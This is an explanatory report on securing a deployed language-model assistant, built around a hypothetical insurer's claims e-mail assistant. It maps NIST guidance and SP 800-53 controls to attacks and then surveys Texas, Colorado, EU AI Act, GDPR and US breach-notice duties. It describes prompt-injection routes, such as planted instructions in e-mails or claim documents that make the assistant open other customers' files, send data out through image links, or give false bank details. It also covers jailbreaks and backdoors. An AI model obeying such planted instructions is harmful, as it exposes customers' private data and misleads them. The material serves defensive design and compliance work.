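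### Attacks the actions barely cover

NIST names prompt injection only once in the action tables, as an example in MS-2.7-007, and does not specify there whether it means direct or indirect injection. A team could type malicious prompts into a chat window, record the action as done, and never test what happens when the model reads a malicious e-mail.

The suggested actions cover other attacks unevenly. MS-2.6-007 addresses jailbreaks by suggesting regular tests of whether users can get around safety measures. MS-2.7-001 lists weight theft as a threat to assess, but no action explains how to store weights securely. MG-3.1-003 suggests reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval but doesn't mention planted documents. No action addresses an agent's memory.

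The largest gap concerns tools. Under GV-4.2-003, organisations should include third-party plug-ins when they document a system's impacts, but no suggested action covers limiting which tools a model can call or requiring approval before it sends something. An appendix passage on incident disclosure describes access control for plug-ins as often "inconsistent or insufficient", but it leads to no action on permissions.

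### What SP 800-53 adds

US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, but it is voluntary for other organisations. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for Least Privilege, which is in the access control family. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, so SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, adds to SC-7, Boundary Protection. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists baseline sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

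A control describes something that should be true of the system. Under AC-6, for example, an account can open only the files it needs, and an auditor can check this by looking at the account's permissions. Carrying out a suggested action such as MS-2.7-007 produces a test report.

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the Profile's actions to controls in the framework's own catalogue, not those in SP 800-53. The matches in the example below are therefore judgements, and another security team might choose differently.

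### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer connects a hosted model to the mailbox where customers ask about their claims. A customer writes to ask when the company will pay for water damage to her kitchen. The model reads her e-mail, searches the claim files, and writes a reply, and a tool sends it. The insurer has not fine-tuned the model, and the assistant keeps no memory between e-mails.

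The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Claim files are private, anyone can write to the mailbox, and replies leave the company. The insurer can't remove any of these conditions without giving up the service, but it can limit which files the assistant opens and where its replies go.

The safer design has ordinary software identify the claim before the model runs, using the claim number and the sender's address, and give the search tool access to only that file. The model then cannot open another customer's file, even if the e-mail contains an instruction to do so. Letting the assistant search every claim file would be simpler, since any customer might write, but one planted instruction could then expose any customer's records.

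An attacker could still forge the sender's address and include a claim number taken from a discarded letter. The sending tool should therefore deliver replies only to the address the insurer has on record for the claim. The reply to a forged e-mail would then go to the customer and reveal nothing to the attacker. This works only if the assistant has no tool for changing the address on record.

Even a reply to the right person can leak data through the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Sending replies as plain text and allowing only links from a fixed list prevents this.

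The claim file is also a risk. It may contain a repairer's invoice, a neighbour's statement or another driver's medical report. Any of these could contain planted instructions, and some contain information the customer should not see. The insurer could keep these documents from the assistant and have staff enter the few facts it needs, such as the repair date and the approved amount.

Finally, a planted instruction could make the assistant give false bank details or promise that the insurer will pay. Software can block any reply that contains an account number and send a claims handler any reply about whether a claim is covered. If the insurer receives 2,000 e-mails a day and each check takes two minutes, checking a tenth of the replies would take almost seven hours of work a day, and checking all of them would take about 67 hours.

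### The control list

The table applies this to each attack. Sponge examples, in the last row, are inputs designed to make a model use as much computing power as possible.

| Attack | Profile action | SP 800-53 control | Who carries it out | Evidence to keep | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection to open another customer's file | MS-2.7-007 | AC-6, Least Privilege | Insurer's IT staff | Account permissions; log of files opened for each e-mail | Other people's details in the customer's own file |
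| Injection to send data out | MS-2.7-007 | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Insurer's IT staff | Tests of each way out; log of blocked messages | An attacker who controls the customer's mailbox |
| Injection to give false information | MS-2.7-007 | SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Claims staff write the rules; IT staff apply them | The rules; a checked sample of replies | False statements that break no rule |
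| Planted document in a claim file | MG-3.1-003 | SR-4, Provenance | Claims staff | Who supplied each document, and when | A false document from a genuine supplier |
| Jailbreak | MS-2.6-007 | CA-8, Penetration Testing | Insurer tests; developer repairs the model | Test results with the model version | Jailbreaks discovered later |
| Training data extraction | MS-2.10-001 | SI-12(2), Minimize Personally Identifiable Information in Testing, Training and Research | Insurer's lawyers; developer | Contract term against training on the insurer's data | The insurer can't inspect the training data |
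| Backdoor in the hosted model | MG-3.1-002 | SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Developer | System card; written answers from the developer | A backdoor nobody has found |
| Model extraction through the insurer's account | MS-2.7-004 | AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Insurer's IT staff | Requests and spending for each API key | Copying that looks like normal use |
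| Weight theft | MS-2.7-001 | SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Developer | Outside audit report, if the developer shares one | Attacks prepared on the stolen model |
| Sponge examples | MS-2.7-007 | SC-5, Denial-of-Service Protection | Insurer limits each task; developer provides capacity | Time and cost of each task | Slow replies |

The insurer can do most of this itself, but for the backdoor and weight theft rows it relies on what the developer is willing to show it. Model extraction is a minor concern here because copying a model by e-mail would be slow, and a stolen API key would be more useful to anyone attempting it.

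NIST's (2026) outline of control guidance for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) supports the strict reading of AC-6 used here. It applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving automated services their own identities and restricting their accounts to specific datasets.

The same outline shows that SC-7(10) is not in the moderate baseline, so an insurer could implement the whole baseline and still lack the control most relevant to data theft through an e-mail assistant.

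Some controls don't transfer well. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources, which would stop strangers' instructions but also shut out customers. For SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That may work for sensor readings, but an instruction to the insurer's assistant can be an ordinary English sentence.

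### Testing the list and keeping evidence

The insurer could write 20 planted instructions, put each one in an e-mail, an attachment and a claim file, and try every combination 25 times, for a total of 1,500 attempts. If none succeeded, the true success rate would probably be below 0.2%, assuming independent attempts. But at 0.2%, an attacker who sent 100 e-mails would still have about an 18% chance of at least one success. The limits on files and addresses matter more than a good test result, because they still apply when the model follows a planted instruction.

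NIST's outline suggests scanning for vulnerabilities when a predictive system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. The insurer can use the same schedule for its injection tests.

Logs should come from the systems the assistant uses. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company argues that the receiving system's log is independent evidence of what an agent did, while the agent's own account is only a claim. The insurer should therefore keep the claim system's record of opened files and the mail server's record of sent messages where the assistant can't alter them. These logs will contain personal data, so they also need access limits and a deletion date.

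RAND recommends clear ways to report harmful outputs. A customer who receives someone else's claim details may notice before the insurer does, so each reply should include an email address that staff check.

### When the assistant has to stop

Suppose a customer reports that a reply contained her neighbour's medical details. The insurer has decided in advance that one confirmed case is enough to stop automatic replies. A staff member revokes the sending tool's permission, which the insurer can do without contacting the developer. The model can keep drafting replies for handlers to check, or the insurer can turn it off. This is an example of the graceful degradation in NIST's definition of resilience, and the matching control is SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures.

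The fallback has to be realistic. Answering 2,000 e-mails a day at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, or the full working day of 22 people. An insurer that has moved those people to other jobs can't switch to manual work at short notice. It could instead send automatic acknowledgements and answer urgent claims first, if it has planned for this.

Staff then use the logs to find the e-mail that caused the leak and any other replies it affected. The federal incident practices of October 2026 treat actions produced by prompt injection as instructed, according to National Law Review, so a leak caused by a planted instruction is not a "control incident" under their definition. The insurer should handle such a leak as a security incident and check whether the law requires it to notify anyone. Before turning automatic replies back on, the insurer should repeat the attack to confirm that the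 repair stops it.

### Secure development: SP 800-218A

NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024, the same month as the Profile. It extends NIST's general guide to secure software development with recommendations for generative AI, such as protecting model weights and checking training data before use. It is for organisations that build models, build products from them or buy those products, and it does not cover running a system after deployment. The insurer can ask its developer whether they follow SP 800-218A, but the document has no rules for the insurer's mailbox.

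On a page last updated in January 2026, NIST (2025) said that a mapping between SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A could help developers, but listed the resources for it as pending.

### The control overlays

The overlays are the closest thing NIST has planned to the insurer's table. To make one, NIST selects controls from SP 800-53, modifies them for a particular kind of system and adds guidance. It can also set values that the controls leave open. For AI systems, NIST starts with the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy and matches them to controls.

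NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when it became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It has five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

The insurer would need the first and third overlays, and NIST intends organisations to be able to combine overlays. Neither was available in early December 2026. The project page had only the January outline for predictive AI, which gives detailed guidance on a sample of controls and covers two examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

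The project is behind schedule. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST planned to publish drafts of the general volume and the predictive overlay by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The January outline also assumes that an organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. A small insurer without these would have to put them in place first.

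### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope. This draft, NIST IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security outcomes for any organisation, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the insurer's assistant itself. The draft explicitly includes language models and agentic systems, and its examples include handling e-mail and making first contact with customers.

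According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. These priorities could help the insurer decide what to do first, but the overlays are meant to provide the detailed controls.

The comment period on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* web page still listed the draft as "Reviewing Comments".

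### The agent identity tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets for managing the identity of AI agents, meaning how other systems recognise an agent and decide what it may do. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. An agent's identity should be separate from those of the people it works for, and the agent should have minimal, temporary access that the organisation can revoke. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from its own decisions, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

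The insurer's assistant should therefore use its own credential rather than a claims handler's login. The credential could cover one claim file and expire when the reply is sent. If something goes wrong, staff can see in the log that the assistant opened the file, and they can revoke its access without locking out the claims handler.

The tenets address planted instructions much more directly than the Profile does. They cover prompt injection, and NIST concludes that "guardrails alone are insufficient". But they are principles, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

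### Is the Profile too general and too old?

NIST wrote the Profile for every sector and for both developers and deployers, and said that organisations would need to adapt the actions, so it would be unreasonable to expect a rule about claim files. It is fairer to criticise NIST for giving deployers little help with adapting the security actions, and people who work with its guidance seem to agree. NIST proposed the overlays after feedback at a workshop, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at another workshop, in January 2026, discussed the need for specific, risk-based guidance and use cases.

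The complaint about agents is stronger. NIST limited the Profile to risks for which there was evidence in July 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, which explains why it doesn't discuss groups of agents working for hours without supervision. But the Profile does cite evidence of risks from tools, in the 2023 study in which Greshake and colleagues hijacked a test e-mail assistant. Its lack of actions on tools is better explained by the working group's remit, which did not include engineering defences. NIST said that later revisions would add risks and actions, but it has not published any.

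NIST's later work covers agents much more directly, but most of it, including its guidance on incidents, is unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main incident response guide, and is considering a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems.

An insurer that wants to launch its assistant now can use the Profile for supplier contracts, testing and shutdown plans, and choose its controls from SP 800-53. It should record why it chose each control so that it can compare its list with the generative and single-agent overlays when NIST publishes them.

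## When security becomes a legal duty: Texas and the European Union

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but legislators can give it legal effect. Texas's AI law protects some companies from its penalties if they follow NIST's Generative AI Profile. The European Union has instead written security duties into its AI Act, though the ones that affect deployers won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An organisation whose AI assistant leaks personal data already has duties under older laws that don't mention AI.

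### What the Texas defence covers

HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's Business and Commerce Code, contains the act's main prohibitions and penalties. Companies may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Other provisions ban certain sexual content and restrict the government's use of social scoring and biometric identification. Healthcare providers must tell patients when their treatment involves AI.

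A defendant is not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback from another person, through testing such as red-teaming, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

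Lawyers' summaries of this provision differ. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats substantial compliance as a complete defence on its own, while Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition that applies when a company discovers its own violation. The wording supports Mondaq, because the clause about the Profile ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way of discovering a violation. On that reading, a company that follows the Profile closely but never reviews its own system gains nothing from this clause, and a company that finds a violation by red-teaming doesn't need to follow the Profile to use the defence.

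Suppose a clinic starts using an AI assistant to help plan treatment and forgets to tell its patients. If an internal audit finds the omission and the clinic has substantially complied with the Profile, it has a defence. The provision suits oversights like this better than it suits the bans on intentional conduct, because a company usually knows what it intended without a review. It might still help a company that discovers prohibited conduct in one of its departments.

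None of the chapter's prohibitions creates a general duty to secure an AI system. An insurer whose assistant leaks claim files has not violated the chapter, so the defence is irrelevant to the leak. If an attacker jailbreaks a company's chatbot and makes it encourage violence, the company lacks the intent required for a violation. The chapter also protects a defendant whose system someone else uses in a prohibited way.

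### Enforcement and the meaning of "substantially"

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the chapter, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not have corrected. For a continuing violation, the penalty can be up to $40,000 a day. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state agency can also suspend or revoke a licence it has granted, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

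The chapter does not define "substantially complies", and no published ruling appears to have interpreted the phrase. It is hard to apply to the Profile because organisations can choose among NIST's suggestions. A company might carry out 60 actions, give good reasons for rejecting 100 others, and never test its assistant for prompt injection. A court would have to decide whether the company had substantially complied despite that omission. It might also have to decide whether the company needed to comply before the violation or only by the time of the review.

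The words "most recent version" also create uncertainty, because a new edition of the Profile could change what the defence requires without any vote in Texas. The safest approach is for a company to record what it did about each action, or why it did nothing, and to update the record when NIST revises the Profile. These records would also help in an investigation, since the attorney general can ask for a system's performance metrics, known limitations, and post-deployment safeguards after a consumer complaint.

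HB 149 does address security in a less prominent provision that amends the state's privacy law. That law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A retailer that sends customer questions to a hosted model would usually be the controller, and the model's developer would be the processor. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* requires the processor to help the controller meet its security duties for personal data in an AI system, and to help with notices if the processor's own system is breached.

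Federal law could still override the Texas rules. In a 2025 message on signing the bill, the Office of the Texas Governor noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate soon removed that ban from the federal bill, but the Trump administration has continued to oppose state regulation of AI.

### Colorado's abandoned safe harbour

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that gave NIST's framework a larger role. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and medical care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could show reasonable care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*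 (2024), also describes a defence for organisations that complied with a designated risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations.

Colorado never implemented this law, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notices to consumers, three years of records and, where commercially reasonable, human review of adverse decisions. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the replacement has no safe harbour for companies that follow the AI RMF or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but normally gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan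 still gave the January date in late November.

The law firm Goodwin expects companies to keep using risk frameworks as evidence of reasonable care, especially if someone sues them for discrimination. That is plausible, but the statute no longer provides that benefit. The replacement does help security in one indirect way, by requiring developers to tell deployers about material updates to the systems it covers. Deployers can then repeat their tests.

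### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds an assistant on a hosted model can therefore be the provider of the assistant, while the model's developer is the provider of the model. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), an organisation with a chatbot under its own brand has had a provider's duty since 2 August 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

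The Act's main security rules cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk areas. Medical devices and other regulated products can also contain high-risk AI. A bank's system that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk. The insurer's assistant, which answers questions about household claims, is probably not high-risk, and neither is an assistant that reports ACME's cash flow.

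Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Providers may also use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

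Article 15's general wording seems to cover prompt injection, though it does not name it. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the model to put her first. She is a third party trying to alter the system's output. If the employer built the tool itself on a hosted model, it is both the provider and the deployer, so Article 15 requires it to deal with the attack. If it bought a finished tool, the supplier has that duty.

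The article requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no maximum attack success rate, so an employer can't be sure whether stopping 95% or 99.9% of hidden instructions would be enough. European standards bodies are writing more detailed requirements. According to Data Protection Report, a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties in the Act.

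Article 26 sets the deployer's duties for a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents, first to the provider.

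These are mostly duties to use and supervise the system properly, not to repair it. But a deployer can accidentally take on the provider's duties too. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A company that starts using its general office assistant to rank job applicants could become the provider without changing any software.

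### The dates after the Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left most duties for model developers in place. The table shows who owes each main security duty and when it applies.

| Article | Main security duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Make a high-risk system robust and secure | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
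| 26 | Supervise a high-risk system, keep logs, report serious incidents | The deployer | The same dates |
| 55 | Protect the largest general-purpose models and their infrastructure | The model's provider | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Violating Article 15 or 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is lower for small companies.

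A high-risk system that enters service before its compliance date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. An employer that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 might therefore avoid Article 15 for some time. Developers regularly retire old models, so many employers will have to replace the hosted model behind their tool, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant design change.

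### The largest models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, which is the Act's clearest duty to guard weights against theft.

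The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's levels match defences to attackers in a similar way. Signatories also commit to protecting unreleased weights, making the interfaces to those weights harder to misuse, screening for insider threats, and testing their security. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would add little risk.

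The Code also gives signatories five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, such as the theft of a model's weights, to send an initial report to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

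Deployers that fine-tune models rarely take on duties under Article 55. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model covered by the article takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, roughly 1/800,000 of the threshold.

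### When an injection leaks personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data in any system. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to secure the data in proportion to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Possible measures include testing the safeguards regularly and maintaining the "confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience" of systems, the same properties that NIST uses. For an e-mail assistant, the measures could reasonably include the file limits and injection tests described in the previous section.

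A leak of personal data through prompt injection is a personal data breach even if nobody broke into a server, because it discloses the data without authorisation. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

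Suppose the insurer from the previous section had chosen the simpler design, in which its assistant can search every claim file. A planted e-mail makes the assistant send an outsider the medical details of 300 people in Ireland and 300 in Texas. Staff confirm the leak at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The table shows the main notices the insurer might owe, including under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer security at banks, insurers and other financial companies.

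| Law | Who receives the notice | Time limit | Latest date in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Irish financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Tuesday 2 March, if the incident is major |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Irish data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 4 March |
| GDPR, Article 34 | People affected in Ireland | Without undue delay | No fixed date, but within days if possible |
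| Texas data breach law | Texas attorney general | 30 days, if at least 250 Texans are affected | 31 March |
| Texas data breach law | People affected in Texas | 60 days, and without unreasonable delay | 30 April |

The insurer won't know everything by Thursday, but the GDPR lets it send details in stages. It does need to know quickly whose data the assistant sent, which it can learn from its logs. Without logs, it might have to warn every customer whose file the assistant could have opened.

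The start of the 72 hours can be hard to determine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If only the supplier can detect the leak, as with EchoLeak, the controller generally becomes aware when the supplier tells it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. An organisation writing its incident plan should check which version is in force.

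In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The court also held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, and that fear of someone misusing the data can count as harm. An insurer that relied only on the low attack success rate its vendor reported would have a weaker case than one that had also restricted file access and tested the finished product.

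### American rules for finance and health

US sector rules also cover AI systems without naming them. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies to many financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. These companies must control access to customer information, oversee their suppliers and have a written incident response plan. If a breach exposes unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers, they must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Banks have 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a computer security incident that seriously disrupts their operations or is reasonably likely to, so they might not have to report a data theft that leaves operations unaffected under this rule.

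Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to protect electronic health records. A hospital generally needs a specific contract with a model's developer before sending the developer patient records. After a breach, the hospital must tell patients within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period. For smaller breaches, it can report to the department after the end of the year.

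### The federal position and Executive Order 14409

As of October 2026, the United States appeared to have no general federal statute on AI security for private deployers. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the federal approach as largely voluntary and mentioned only proposed legislation on mandatory testing. Congress could still pass such a law, so a deployer should check that none exists before relying on its absence. The FTC can also act under its general power against unfair business practices. A federal appeals court confirmed in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham that this power covers poor data security.

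President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly directs federal agencies to strengthen government systems, set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and develop a secret test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using this provision to create a licensing requirement, and it places no duty on an ordinary deployer.

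The clearinghouse could help deployers if it distributes patches quickly. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary reviews will leave gaps if major developers don't take part, and that a central store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A deployer can therefore lose a hosted model through a government decision as well as a technical failure, which is another reason to have a fallback.

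### Who pays for the loss

No published ruling appears to have settled how a developer and a deployer should share a loss caused by prompt injection. Courts would have to apply general rules, and the outcome would depend partly on who brings the claim.

Customers will usually turn to the company they deal with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case did not involve an attack on the chatbot, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but it shows why a deployer can't expect to escape liability by blaming its software.

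Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a violation can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. If both are responsible, the person can recover the full amount from either, and whoever pays can claim the other's share. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If the insurer's own software gave the assistant access to every claim file, the insurer would probably recover little from the developer.

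Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), divides responsibility more explicitly. Courts must allocate relative fault between developers and deployers, and a developer is liable only when the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own conduct to the other party are generally void. These rules apply only to discrimination claims, so the law leaves companies free to agree on who pays for a data leak.

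The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable if a security flaw makes the product defective and causes injury, property damage, or the loss or corruption of private data. It remains liable to the injured person even if an attacker exploited the flaw. But only individuals can claim, so the insurer couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses from the developer. The directive also wouldn't cover a disclosure of personal data that caused none of these harms.

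How the two companies divide the loss therefore depends mostly on their contract. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the insurer pays $200,000 a year and a leak costs it $2 million, it could recover at most a tenth of its loss under such a cap, even if the developer were entirely at fault. Many suppliers also promise to cover copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise wouldn't cover a data breach.

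A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches and for help with investigations. It should also set a deadline for the supplier to report incidents. A 24-hour deadline is easier to enforce than "without undue delay", and it lets the deployer's staff start working out sooner whom they have to notify.
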